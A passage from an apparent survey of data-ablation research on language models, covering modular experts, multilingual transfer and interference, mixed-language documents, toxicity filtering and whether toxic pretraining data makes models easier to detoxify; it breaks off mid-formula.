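Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, keep the sources apart from the start. They train a separate copy of a model on each part of a corpus, then average the parameters of several copies to imitate a model trained on those parts together. If $n$ copies have the average $\bar\theta$, the average without copy $k$ is

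$$\bar\theta_{-k} = \frac{n\bar\theta - \theta_k}{n-1}.$$

After $n$ training runs, a developer could build a leave-group-out model for every group by arithmetic, along with any other combination.

Averaging tends to fail when networks have drifted far apart, so Na and colleagues started all the copies from the same model, which had 130 million parameters and had been trained on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia and old books. They trained each copy on about a billion tokens of academic papers from one field and period, then compared averages of two or three copies with models trained on the same papers together. On nine test sets of other kinds of text, the perplexities of the averaged and jointly trained models had a correlation of 0.96 for pairs and 0.95 for triples. On unseen papers from the training fields, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.77.

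The perplexities of the small averaged models also correlated at 0.93 with those of 1.1-billion-parameter models trained on the combined data. Scoring all 231 pairs of 22 academic fields would take about 640 GPU-hours with averaging and 2,688 with a separate training run for each pair.

These results are encouraging for comparing mixtures, but none of the experiments tested removal. They all compared mixtures with the same number of parts, and Na and colleagues did not check whether averages can predict the effect of removing a part. Ranking removals against one another would fit their set-up better, since each leaves $n-1$ parts. But dropping one field out of 22 moves the average by only 1/21 of the distance between that field's copy and the average, so the differences between removals would be much smaller than those between pairs of fields. Dropping copies also cannot undo the training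 on the first 42 billion tokens, which was more than the copies' later training in every experiment.

### Deleting a source's own parameters

A source can also have its own part of a single model. In each layer of a typical language model, an attention block combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for a given token.

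*DEMix Layers* (2021) describes an early design of this kind, with one expert per domain and shared attention blocks that train on all the data. It also compares dropping a domain's expert with retraining without the domain, which is the most important comparison here. The retrained models were trained on old books from Project Gutenberg in place of the removed domain, so its data was replaced rather than simply left out. The table gives a small model's perplexity on each domain with all the experts in place, and how much it rose when the domain was removed in each way.

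| Domain | All experts | Rise, expert dropped | Rise, retrained without domain | First rise as share of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 12.4 | +6.2 | +9.5 | 65% |
| Computer science | 15.7 | +6.7 | +9.7 | 69% |
| 1B (news sentences) | 13.7 | +11.8 | +16.7 | 71% |
| Reddit | 34.4 | +13.4 | +16.9 | 79% |
| Reviews | 20.5 | +18.5 | +22.5 | 82% |
| Legal | 8.9 | +12.0 | +13.8 | 87% |
| RealNews | 18.9 | +7.8 | +6.1 | 128% |
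| WebText (web pages) | 20.9 | +6.4 | +4.5 | 142% |
| Average | 18.2 | +10.3 | +12.4 | 83% |

In six domains, dropping the expert raised perplexity by 65% to 87% as much as retraining without the domain did, because the model's shared parts kept what they had learned from that domain. In the other two, WebText and RealNews, dropping the expert raised perplexity more than retraining did. Both cover many topics and overlap with other domains. The retrained model also had eight experts, one more than the cut-down model, and its Gutenberg expert may have made up for part of the loss. The bias can therefore go either way, and a developer who didn't know its direction could not correct for it.

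Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoid leaving traces in the shared parts by freezing them. They first trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner then takes this model, adds a copy of its feed-forward networks, and trains only that copy and a vector that helps decide which tokens the copy processes. The original networks, called the public expert, stay frozen and active during this training, so the new expert learns to work alongside them. The developer then combines all the experts into one model, in which the four best-matching experts process each token.

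Nobody has to share data, and deleting an owner's expert and vector deletes every parameter that the owner's data changed. This leaves exactly the model that would exist if that owner had never taken part. An optional last step, which tunes all the vectors together on public text resembling the private data, weakens this guarantee slightly. FlexOlmo thus gives a true leave-group-out effect for models built this way. This is a smaller-budget removal, because deleting the source also removes the 50 billion tokens of training on it.

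Shi and colleagues built a version with seven private or simulated private datasets. When they dropped the news expert, the model got worse at writing news articles but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. The full model scored 80.7 on news writing, while the public model, with no added experts, scored 76.0. Dropping all seven experts would lower scores much more in mathematics, from 48.5 to 8.2, and in programming, from 17.2 to 1.1.

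Substitutes remain a problem even when a source can be deleted exactly. The mathematics expert alone scored 15.8 on the programming tests, not far below the code expert's 21.0, so a developer who deleted only the code expert might see little change.

A source's effect in a modular model may also differ from its effect in an ordinary one. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with three added experts averaged 47.8 over all tests, while a mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data, with twice the computation, averaged 51.5. On programming, they scored 17.3 and 27.0. Joint training lets every source change the shared layers and the other experts, which FlexOlmo prevents by design. A publisher whose articles went into a conventionally trained model can't use a modular model to learn what effect those articles had.

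Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that freezing the shared layers badly weakened experts in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. They instead let each expert's training change some or all of the shared layers, then averaged those layers across the experts. Deleting an expert from the finished model would not remove its influence on the averaged layers. But a developer who has kept the separate experts can average their shared layers again without the deleted expert's and retrain only the router, the small component that assigns tokens to experts.

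Morrison and colleagues added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety in that order, so comparing their last two models shows what the safety expert contributed. The original model scored 51.3 on safety. The first three experts raised this to 74.9, and the safety expert raised it to 94.0 without changing any other category by more than 2 points. Although none of the first three specialised in safety, they supplied more than half of the total improvement, perhaps because their training included general instruction data.

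All these designs require the developer to choose the groups before training. In an ordinary mixture of experts, training determines what each expert does, and the experts need not correspond to sources or even topics. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) describes removing one expert that a model had selected for text about a concept such as religion or clock times. This did not reliably harm predictions about the concept more than removing a comparable expert did, possibly because the other experts compensated.

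Separate experts also take up memory. Each expert added to FlexOlmo has about 4 billion parameters, which is manageable for seven datasets but not for thousands of publishers. *FlexMoRE* (2026) reports compressed versions of those experts that kept or improved most test scores with a third of the memory. Even at that size, a developer could give separate experts to at most a few large contributors and would have to pool the rest.

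## Removing or adding a language in multilingual models

Training data seems easy to group by language. A developer can sort web pages into clearly labeled groups, then ask how the French pages affect the model's German. Adding a language makes a model useful to more people, but it may make the model worse at English or at a small language the developer particularly cares about.

Adding or removing a language affects a model's performance on the others through two opposing mechanisms. The first is cross-lingual transfer. Languages share words, grammar and subject matter, so a model that has learned Spanish already has much of what it needs to predict Portuguese. The second is competition. A model has a limited number of parameters, so storing Finnish case endings leaves less room for English facts. If the training budget is also fixed, every Finnish token replaces a token in another language.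 When adding languages makes a model worse at the ones it already had, researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. They usually mean the competition for parameters, but an experiment with a fixed number of tokens measures the combined effect of competition for parameters and for training tokens.

### Keeping one language's text fixed

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) isolated the competition for parameters by adding text from other languages without reducing the target language's own text. They trained over 10,000 small models for 252 target languages. Each model received between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of its target language, depending on how much text existed. Most models also received 10 million to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages, either the ten most similar to the target or the ten least similar. These additions increased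 the total amount of training data, so removing the ten languages would leave a smaller training budget.

Losses in different languages aren't comparable, so Chang and colleagues converted them into amounts of text. They first trained models on each target language alone, using datasets of several sizes, and fitted a curve of performance against number of tokens. They then found the point on the curve that matched a multilingual model's performance. If a model trained on 1 million tokens of Welsh plus text in other languages predicts Welsh as well as a model trained on 1.2 million tokens of Welsh alone, the other languages helped as much as 20% more Welsh text would have.

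The table gives averages for the largest models, which had about 45 million parameters.

| Target-language tokens | Added tokens | Equivalent change in target-language text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 million, similar languages | +33% |
| 1 million | 100 million, dissimilar languages | +22% |
| 1 million | 1 billion, similar languages | +22% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion, similar languages | −63% |

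In the best case, 100 million tokens of related languages helped as much as 330,000 tokens of the target language, a ratio of about 300 to 1. For a language with few speakers, the related text may still be worth adding, because it already exists and more text in the target language may not.

In the last row, the added languages did as much harm as deleting 63% of the target language's text would have done. For the smallest models, with about 9 million parameters, the figure was 88%. The harm shrinks as models grow, which suggests that the languages were competing for parameters. When the target language had plenty of text, adding similar languages did slightly more harm than adding dissimilar ones, which surprised Chang and colleagues.

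Among the small languages, syntactic similarity accounted for 24.2% of the variation in performance. Adding vocabulary similarity and geographical distance raised this only to 26.4%. So the models seem to have benefited from more than shared words, though syntactic similarity may partly reflect membership of the same language family.

A model with 45 million parameters runs out of capacity much sooner than a commercial one, so the 63% figure should not be applied to modern models. Later studies tested whether the harm disappears in models with billions of parameters.

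### A score for each pair of languages

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, partly to build a matrix showing how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others.

To score source language $s$ for target language $t$, they train a model with 2 billion parameters on $d = 42$ billion tokens of the target language alone and record its loss. They train a second model on equal parts of both languages, and count the total tokens $\sigma$ that it needs to reach the same loss on the target. The transfer score is

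$$\text{score}(s\to t) = -\frac{\sigma-2d}{d} = 2-\frac{\sigma}{d}.$$

If the source language has no effect, the second model needs the same 42 billion tokens of the target language, or 84 billion tokens in total, and the score is zero. A positive score means the source language helps, and a negative score means it interferes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Spanish is the source, Portuguese is the target, and the bilingual model matches the Portuguese-only model's loss after 75.6 billion tokens. The score is $2 - 75.6/42 = 0.2$. Half of the 75.6 billion tokens are Portuguese, so the bilingual model needed 37.8 billion Portuguese tokens instead of 42 billion, which is 10% fewer. This percentage saving is always half the score. For the reverse entry, from Portuguese to Spanish, the experimenters use the same bilingual model but compare its Spanish loss with that of a Spanish-only model.

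Most language pairs interfere, with an average score of −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for the rest. On the formula's scale, this means the bilingual models needed about 12% and 20% more target-language text, respectively, than the monolingual ones. Some close relatives were clear exceptions, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five best sources for 19 of the 30 languages in the main matrix, more than any other language. However, even one of a language's five best sources can harm it. Urdu and Pashto, for example, had markedly negative scores with every language.

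Transfer is not symmetric in general. Across all pairs, the scores in the two directions had a correlation of −0.11, so whether one language helps another is almost no guide to the reverse. One caption in the paper describes "strong symmetry", which is fair for pairs that share both a family and a script, such as French and Spanish, whose two scores tend to be close. But pairs like Russian and Vietnamese can have very different scores in the two directions. MIT's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026) provides the scores in a file with target languages in the rows and source languages in the columns, and a developer who confuses the two could easily choose the wrong language.

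Most entries are estimates. Longpre and colleagues trained bilingual models for the 45 pairings of ten widely used languages, which gives 90 scores, one in each direction. For the other entries, they took a model already trained on about 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded how its loss on the others changed. A regression then predicted the bilingual scores from these changes, with a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.85 on the measured pairs. But the ten measured languages all have a fair amount of text, so nobody has checked the predictions for languages with little text, such as Pashto. The regression also uses the difference between how much the source and the target gain from further training on their own text. That difference changes sign when the pair is reversed, so the method may have produced some of the asymmetry.

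He, Benhaim and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a much simpler law, in which the loss on a language family depends only on that family's own share of the training data. Under this law, a developer could replace Japanese text with Arabic without affecting the loss on German. Longpre and colleagues tested the law on mixtures they had not used for fitting, and its $R^2$ was 0.70. Their own law reached 0.82 when it included separate terms for the three languages that most often accompanied the target, but only 0.66 when it treated all the other languages alike. A family's own share therefore predicts much of the variation in loss, but which other languages are present also matters.

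### The cost of doubling the number of languages

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on equal shares of 4 to 50 languages and fitted a law in which the two mechanisms appear as separate terms:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D_t^{\beta}}.$$

$K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D_t$ the number of tokens in each language. The fitted values were $\phi = 0.11$ and $\psi = -0.04$. Doubling the number of languages therefore raises the first term, which represents limited capacity, by about 8%. It lowers the second, which represents limited data, by about 3%, because training on one language helps the model somewhat with the others.

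Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in a summary for Google also called *ATLAS*, calculate that a model needs 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text to support twice as many languages without getting worse at any of them. Each language then has 83% as many tokens as before. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.96 times the computation. Training a second model of the original kind for the new languages would bring the total to twice the computation, so sharing one model saves only about 2%, which means that transfer and competition nearly cancel.

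That result is an average over languages with equal shares of the data. English gains less from other languages than they gain from it, and the study found that multilingual training reduced efficiency most for English. But interference was weaker in larger models, as in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Pairs of languages that interfered in small models had scores closer to zero in large ones.

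### From 25 languages to 400

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of budget directly. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on English and 29 other languages, varying the share of English in two ways.

One set of runs increased the share of English while keeping the total at 100 billion tokens. The average loss on the other languages hardly changed until English reached about 40% of the data, and then it rose. At 40%, English had replaced 40 billion tokens from the other languages. Either the English text compensated for their removal, or those last 40 billion tokens had added little.

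In the other set, the 29 languages kept 90 billion tokens, and up to 135 billion tokens of English were added. Loss on the 29 languages stayed about the same even when English was 60% of the data. With the fixed total, the same 60% left them only 40 billion tokens and raised their loss. The damage came from removing the other languages' text, so a percentage limit on English would not address the cause.

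Foroutan and colleagues then varied the number of languages, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Every run had 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion divided among the other languages. Under natural sampling, each language's share was proportional to the amount of its text on the web. Under temperature sampling, it was proportional to that amount raised to the power 1/3.3, which favours small languages. A language with a thousandth as much text as another then gets about an eighth as many tokens.

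| Other languages | Tokens for the largest 25, natural (billions) | English loss, natural | Tokens for the largest 25, temperature (billions) | English loss, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60.1 | 2.678 | 60.1 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 55.8 | 2.678 | 40.2 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 55.1 | 2.682 | 30.5 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 55.0 | 2.680 | 25.3 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 55.0 | 2.678 | 22.1 | 2.707 |

The losses under natural sampling are weaker evidence against the curse of multilinguality than they appear, because the added languages had so few tokens. In the run with 400 languages, the 375 added languages had only about 5 billion tokens between them, and the smallest 200 had roughly 10 million. Training on so little text in a language is unlikely to do the model much harm or to teach it the language.

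Temperature sampling is the tougher test because it moved 38 billion tokens away from the largest 25 languages. The English loss rose by 0.032 nats, although the amount of English had not changed. Repeated runs of other small models have varied by only about 0.004 nats, so this is probably more than seed noise. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rise to the poorer quality of the text available in very small languages. They also suggest that English benefits from large related languages such as German and French, which lost tokens in these runs. The effect is small, lowering the probability the model gives the right token by about 3%.

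The benchmark scores are harder to explain. With 25 languages, the average score on English tests was 50.1 with natural sampling and 43.2 with temperature sampling, yet the English losses differed by only 0.003 nats. If help from German and French caused this gap in scores, the losses should have differed more too. Comparing different numbers of languages under the same sampling method seems safer than comparing the two methods.

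Under temperature sampling, loss rose more for the other languages than for English. For those in the original 25, it rose by up to about 0.1 nats as the number of languages grew to 400. The increase was smaller when Foroutan and colleagues held the existing languages' tokens fixed each time they added more languages.

These experiments do not necessarily contradict the mostly negative scores in *ATLAS*, because the comparisons differ. Longpre and colleagues compared bilingual models with monolingual ones, whereas none of the runs in the table trained on the 40 billion English tokens alone. The runs therefore measure any harm from going from 25 extra languages to 400, but not from adding the first 25.

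The studies also differ on which languages help most. For a group of mainly Slavic languages, Foroutan and colleagues tested English, Russian or both as part of the training data. English worked as well as Russian until it made up about half of the data, despite its different script. Russian was slightly better at 60% and above, and combining the two gave the lowest loss. English web text is more varied than Russian, which may compensate for English being less closely related to the group. A developer choosing a language to train alongside a small one therefore has reason to consider the quality of the available text as well as language family and script.

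### Foreign text that stays behind

These experiments assume that the experimenter knows which text is in which language. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that datasets developers had described as English contained hundreds of millions of tokens in other languages, even where those languages made up less than 1% of the text. The more text a dataset contained in another language, the better the resulting models did in that language. By comparison, Chang and colleagues could find 100 million tokens for only 48 of their 252 languages.

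A developer who deletes all the pages labelled French has therefore not produced a model without French. A 1% error rate in the labels is probably harmless when measuring the model's loss on English, but it matters when measuring its ability in French.

Hidden English text may also explain a result from Foroutan and colleagues. They trained models on 1,834 languages, not including English, and found that the loss on English fell as they gave more of the training budget to large languages. They attribute this to languages like German and French being close to English. But German and French web pages often contain English sentences, which would have the same effect. The correlation with English performance was also slightly higher for the Slavic languages (0.85) than for the Germanic ones (0.81), the opposite of what we would expect if closeness to English were the cause. Since the shares of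 all the large languages rose together, we can't tell from this experiment which of them helped, or how.

### Documents in two languages

Some documents contain text in two languages, such as a thesis with its abstract in French and English. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examines the role of this incidental bilingual text in translation by PaLM, a Google language model. An ablation can test that role by removing the bilingual documents while keeping the other documents in both languages.

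Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, carried out this ablation for English paired with German, Spanish and French. They first ran a language classifier on each sentence and flagged documents that mixed languages. A large language model then checked the flagged documents and sorted the confirmed ones, about 2% of the corpus, into three types. Translations made up 14%, and 72% were code-switching documents, which mix languages without translating, as when an English article quotes a French song. The remaining 14% combined unrelated text, such as an English page with a French notice about installing software.

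For each language pair, Shao and colleagues trained four models with 1.35 billion parameters, each on a different version of the data. All were trained for the same number of steps, so these were same-budget removals. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human translation.

| Direction | All documents | No bilingual documents | Only translations put back | Only code-switching put back |
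|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Mean of the six directions | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

Removing 2% of the documents cut the models' translation score by more than half. Putting back the translations, around 0.3% of the corpus, recovered 83% of the loss. Each figure comes from a single model, but scores fell by at least 10 points in every translation direction, which is too much to plausibly be variation between random seeds.

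Other abilities depended much less on these documents. Question-answering scores fell by up to about 10% on average when the question and the passage were in different languages, and scores on tests of understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. When translating, the models trained without bilingual documents kept the gist of a sentence but lost details. One dropped the word "immediately", and another turned a man's "kids" into his "family". Shao and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to match the meanings of whole sentences across languages by training on each language separately, but needs to train on translations to match individual words.

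So a developer who removed the bilingual documents and measured only reasoning would conclude that they were worthless. The model's remaining translation ability, at 9.8 points, may come from this matching of meanings or from short foreign phrases that the filter missed.

*Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports a much larger effect on general performance. The experimenters replaced every code-switching document in the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a comparable document that had no code-switching. Perplexity rose from 40.5 to 66.0, an increase in loss of about 0.49 nats, and benchmark scores fell by about 5 points. This is hard to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' finding of little change outside translation. The two studies may have defined the group differently. If "code-switching" covered every document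 with two languages, the experimenters would have removed translations too. The replacement documents may also have contained less text in the smaller languages.

A more recent experiment agrees better with Shao and colleagues. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested whether artificially mixing languages would help a model use facts from English text in Arabic and vice versa. In 1% to 60% of the documents eligible for mixing, each word had a 1% to 50% chance of being replaced with its translation. None of these amounts appeared to help the model share knowledge between the languages. English and Arabic shared no vocabulary in this setting, so the result may not extend to languages that do.

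### When another language does harm

Whether adding a language harms an existing one depends first on what the developer holds fixed. *ATLAS* expresses this through the effective amount of data for the target language. In simplified form,

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_t + \tau D_o,$$

where $D_t$ is the number of target-language tokens, $D_o$ the number of other tokens, and $\tau$ the worth of one of those other tokens to the target. If the target language keeps its text, each added token changes $D_{\text{eff}}$ by $\tau$, so the addition does harm only if $\tau$ is negative. If the total is fixed, each added token also displaces a token of the target language. The change is then $\tau - 1$, which is harmful whenever $\tau$ is below 1.

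For any $\tau$ between 0 and 1, smaller-budget and same-budget removals give opposite answers about whether the other languages help with English. Suppose a model trains on 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of other languages, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The effective amount of English data is then 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 46 billion tokens. Removing the other languages and training on a smaller budget lowers it to 40 billion, so they appear to have helped. Replacing them with English to keep the same budget raises it to 100 billion, so they appear to have done great harm.

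The transfer scores keep the target language's tokens fixed in this sense, because a score of zero means the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens in total to match a model trained on the target alone. With a fixed total, a half-and-half mixture would need a score of 1 to do as well on the target. The invented score of 0.2 for Spanish and Portuguese is far below that, and the published averages are below zero. Replacing some of a language's text with another language will therefore nearly always do harm if the first language has plenty of unused text. English is the clearest example, with 2.8 trillion tokens in the web collection that Longpre and colleagues used. The harm can be small if English keeps enough tokens and the model is large. The last row of the table from Chang and colleagues suggests that in a very small model, even keeping all of the text doesn't prevent harm.

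Small languages are different because their text runs out. The same collection has only 770 million tokens of Swahili, so a model would have to pass through all of it about 55 times to train on 42 billion tokens. Repeated text teaches a model less each time. In the full *ATLAS* law, the worth of one more repeated token is

$$e^{-\lambda(D_t/U-1)},$$

where $U$ is the amount of distinct text, $D_t/U$ is the number of passes, and $\lambda$ controls how fast the benefit fades. With an illustrative $\lambda$ of 0.5, a repeated token is worth less than 0.1 of a fresh one after about six passes. From then on, a token from another language with $\tau = 0.1$ does more good than another repetition, even with a fixed total.

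A developer who wants a good Swahili model can also train on many languages first and then on Swahili alone. Longpre and colleagues tested this order on several languages with 2-billion-parameter models. Starting from the 420-language model gave a lower loss than starting from scratch until the second stage had used 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. This comparison leaves out the compute used for the original multilingual training, which matters little if someone has already published the model. Few small languages have anywhere near enough text to reach the point where training from scratch catches up. Multilingual training is much more likely to hurt them when a developer keeps adding languages without increasing the total amount of training, as in the temperature-sampling runs, because each added language takes away some of the little training they had.

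## Toxic text, hazardous knowledge and writing about AI

A developer whose model insults people, or gives out too much information about dangerous viruses, will want to find the training data responsible, remove them and retrain. Ablations can test whether this works. In two experiments, including certain text made a model behave worse straight after pretraining but better after further training.

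### Filtering out toxic documents

Besides removing domains from the Pile, Longpre and colleagues filtered training data by toxicity and pretrained a new 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. They scored every document with the Perspective API, a classifier that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be obscene, insulting or threatening, and removed all documents that scored above a chosen threshold.

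They measured how much toxic text a model produced by having it continue prompts about gender, race and religion, along with prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of 100,000 text openings, and scoring the continuations with the Perspective API. They measured how well it recognised toxic text by fine-tuning it on labelled examples and testing it on four test sets of offensive or hateful statements. The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on all of C4, a large web dataset.

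| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |

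The strictest filter halved the amount of toxic text the model produced, but it also made the model worse at recognising such text. Most of that loss was on DynaHate, a set of statements written to fool classifiers. The score on its hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while scores on two easier test sets fell by less than 2 points. A company that wants its model to moderate a forum might therefore prefer to keep the toxic documents, or even to remove the least toxic ones, which improved recognition.

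Longpre and colleagues note that the filters may have hurt question answering simply by leaving less text, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since removing the least toxic 8% and filtering out low-quality pages both improved the scores. The quality filter also made models about 7% to 11% more prone to produce toxic text. Books may partly explain such results, since the classifiers rated them as both unusually high in quality and unusually toxic.

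Each row comes from a single model. The paper gives two sets of scores for training on all of C4, and they differ by up to 1.9 points on individual recognition tests, so the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The steady trend across five thresholds is more convincing. A more serious weakness is that the same classifier chose the documents to remove and scored the models' output. If it misses some kind of abuse, that abuse stays in the training data and goes uncounted in the output, so the true reduction in toxicity may be smaller than 52%.

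### Bias that no single source explains

One part of the test measured how often a model wrote something toxic after a mention of a social group. After training on the full Pile, 4.6% of continuations were toxic, give or take 0.7 points. Removing any one of the nine domains left the figure between 4.0% and 4.8%, within the margin of error. But when Longpre and colleagues removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.5, from any domain, the figure fell to 2.2%.

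The amount of data removed doesn't explain the difference. The filter removed 19% of the Pile, while dropping Common Crawl removed 27% and left the figure at 4.3%. What matters is how the harmful text is distributed. Let $r$ be the share of harmful text in the whole dataset and $r_k$ its share within source $k$, which supplies a fraction $p_k$ of the tokens. After same-budget removal of source $k$, the share of harmful text is

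$$r_{-k}=\frac{r-p_k r_k}{1-p_k}.$$

If every source is 2% harmful, then $r_k = r$ and the harmful share stays at 2% whichever source the developer drops. Even if Common Crawl were 4% harmful and everything else 2%, removing it would lower the overall share only from about 2.5% to 2%. Because every source contributes to the problem, a developer who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them caused it.

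Toxic replies are only one form of social bias. A polite sentence that assumes a nurse is a woman would pass a toxicity filter, and such text is probably spread even more evenly across sources than insults are. Isonuma and Titov used sentences about occupations and pronouns, which come closer to testing for this kind of bias.

### Classifiers or attribution?

Filtering requires finding the harmful documents. A classifier uses only a document's content. Data attribution starts from a model's bad output and searches for the training examples that contributed to it, so in principle it could find harmful data that don't look harmful. Isonuma and Titov's unlearning scores attribute outputs to whole datasets, though they correlated at only about 0.4 with the effects of real removals on toxic text.

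Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on single examples in *DATE-LM*. For each of three datasets of unsafe conversations, they mixed 66 to 97 of the conversations with 10,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned language models on the mixture. Leaving out the unsafe conversations reduced the share of test prompts that drew the most harmful grade of answer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 4 to 24 percentage points. The largest drop, from 86% to 62%, came from leaving 66 conversations out of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter model.

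Each method then ranked the training examples from most to least suspicious. The score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve. For each unsafe example, one can calculate what share of the examples ranked at least as high are unsafe, and the score is roughly the average of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. In the second version of the test, the training data also included 66 to 121 conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

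| Method | Unsafe examples only | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI's moderation service (classifier) | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Similarity of internal activations, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS (gradient-based attribution), 1-billion-parameter model | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| LESS, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.63 | 0.37 |
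| Influence functions (EKFAC), 1-billion-parameter model | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The best classifiers beat every gradient-based method, and the refusals hardly affected them. The attribution methods often ranked refusals among the most suspicious examples, apparently because a refusal repeats the topic and wording of the harmful request. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples would therefore also delete some that teach the model to refuse. The only method to beat the classifiers compared the model's internal activations on training examples with those on known unsafe examples. It requires no gradients, and Jiao and colleagues count it as a baseline rather than an attribution method. Like the attribution methods, it did much worse when refusals were present.

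WildGuard may have had a small advantage because its developers also created one of the three unsafe datasets, but Llama Guard came from a different company and did nearly as well. OpenAI's service did poorly, which shows that the choice of classifier matters a lot. For finding openly toxic examples, a good classifier works better than influence methods and is easier to use. Two of the influence methods needed too much memory and computation to run on the 8-billion-parameter model.

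This test rewards methods for finding examples that people have labelled unsafe. It doesn't measure whether removing those examples would make the finished model better. Jiao and colleagues checked this for LESS by retraining without the 30 examples it ranked most suspicious, and report that the model became safer. But those were fine-tuning examples, and toxic text in pretraining can have a different effect.

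### Adding 4chan to the training data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to C4, a clean dataset. They pretrained models with about 1 billion parameters on some 20 billion tokens of C4, then repeated the training with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, making up 5% to 25% of the data. The amount of C4 stayed constant, so removing the 4chan posts would be a smaller-budget removal, meaning that the model would train on less data in total. They trained two models with different seeds for each mixture.

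As expected, more 4chan text made the models more toxic. Li and colleagues then tried several ways to make them less toxic, including steering, which shifts some of a model's internal activations while it writes, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and models trained with 10%. The first two scores in each group are average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen and *RealToxicityPrompts*. The third is the loss on ordinary web text, which shows whether the treatment has damaged the model.

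| Treatment | No 4chan: ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
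| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On both sets of prompts, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic without treatment but less toxic after every treatment. The benefit was largest when 4chan text made up around 10% to 15% of the training data, and it shrank at higher shares. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models.

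Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts. At each step, a model's internal state is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in this space. Because a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, and some overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept,

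$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

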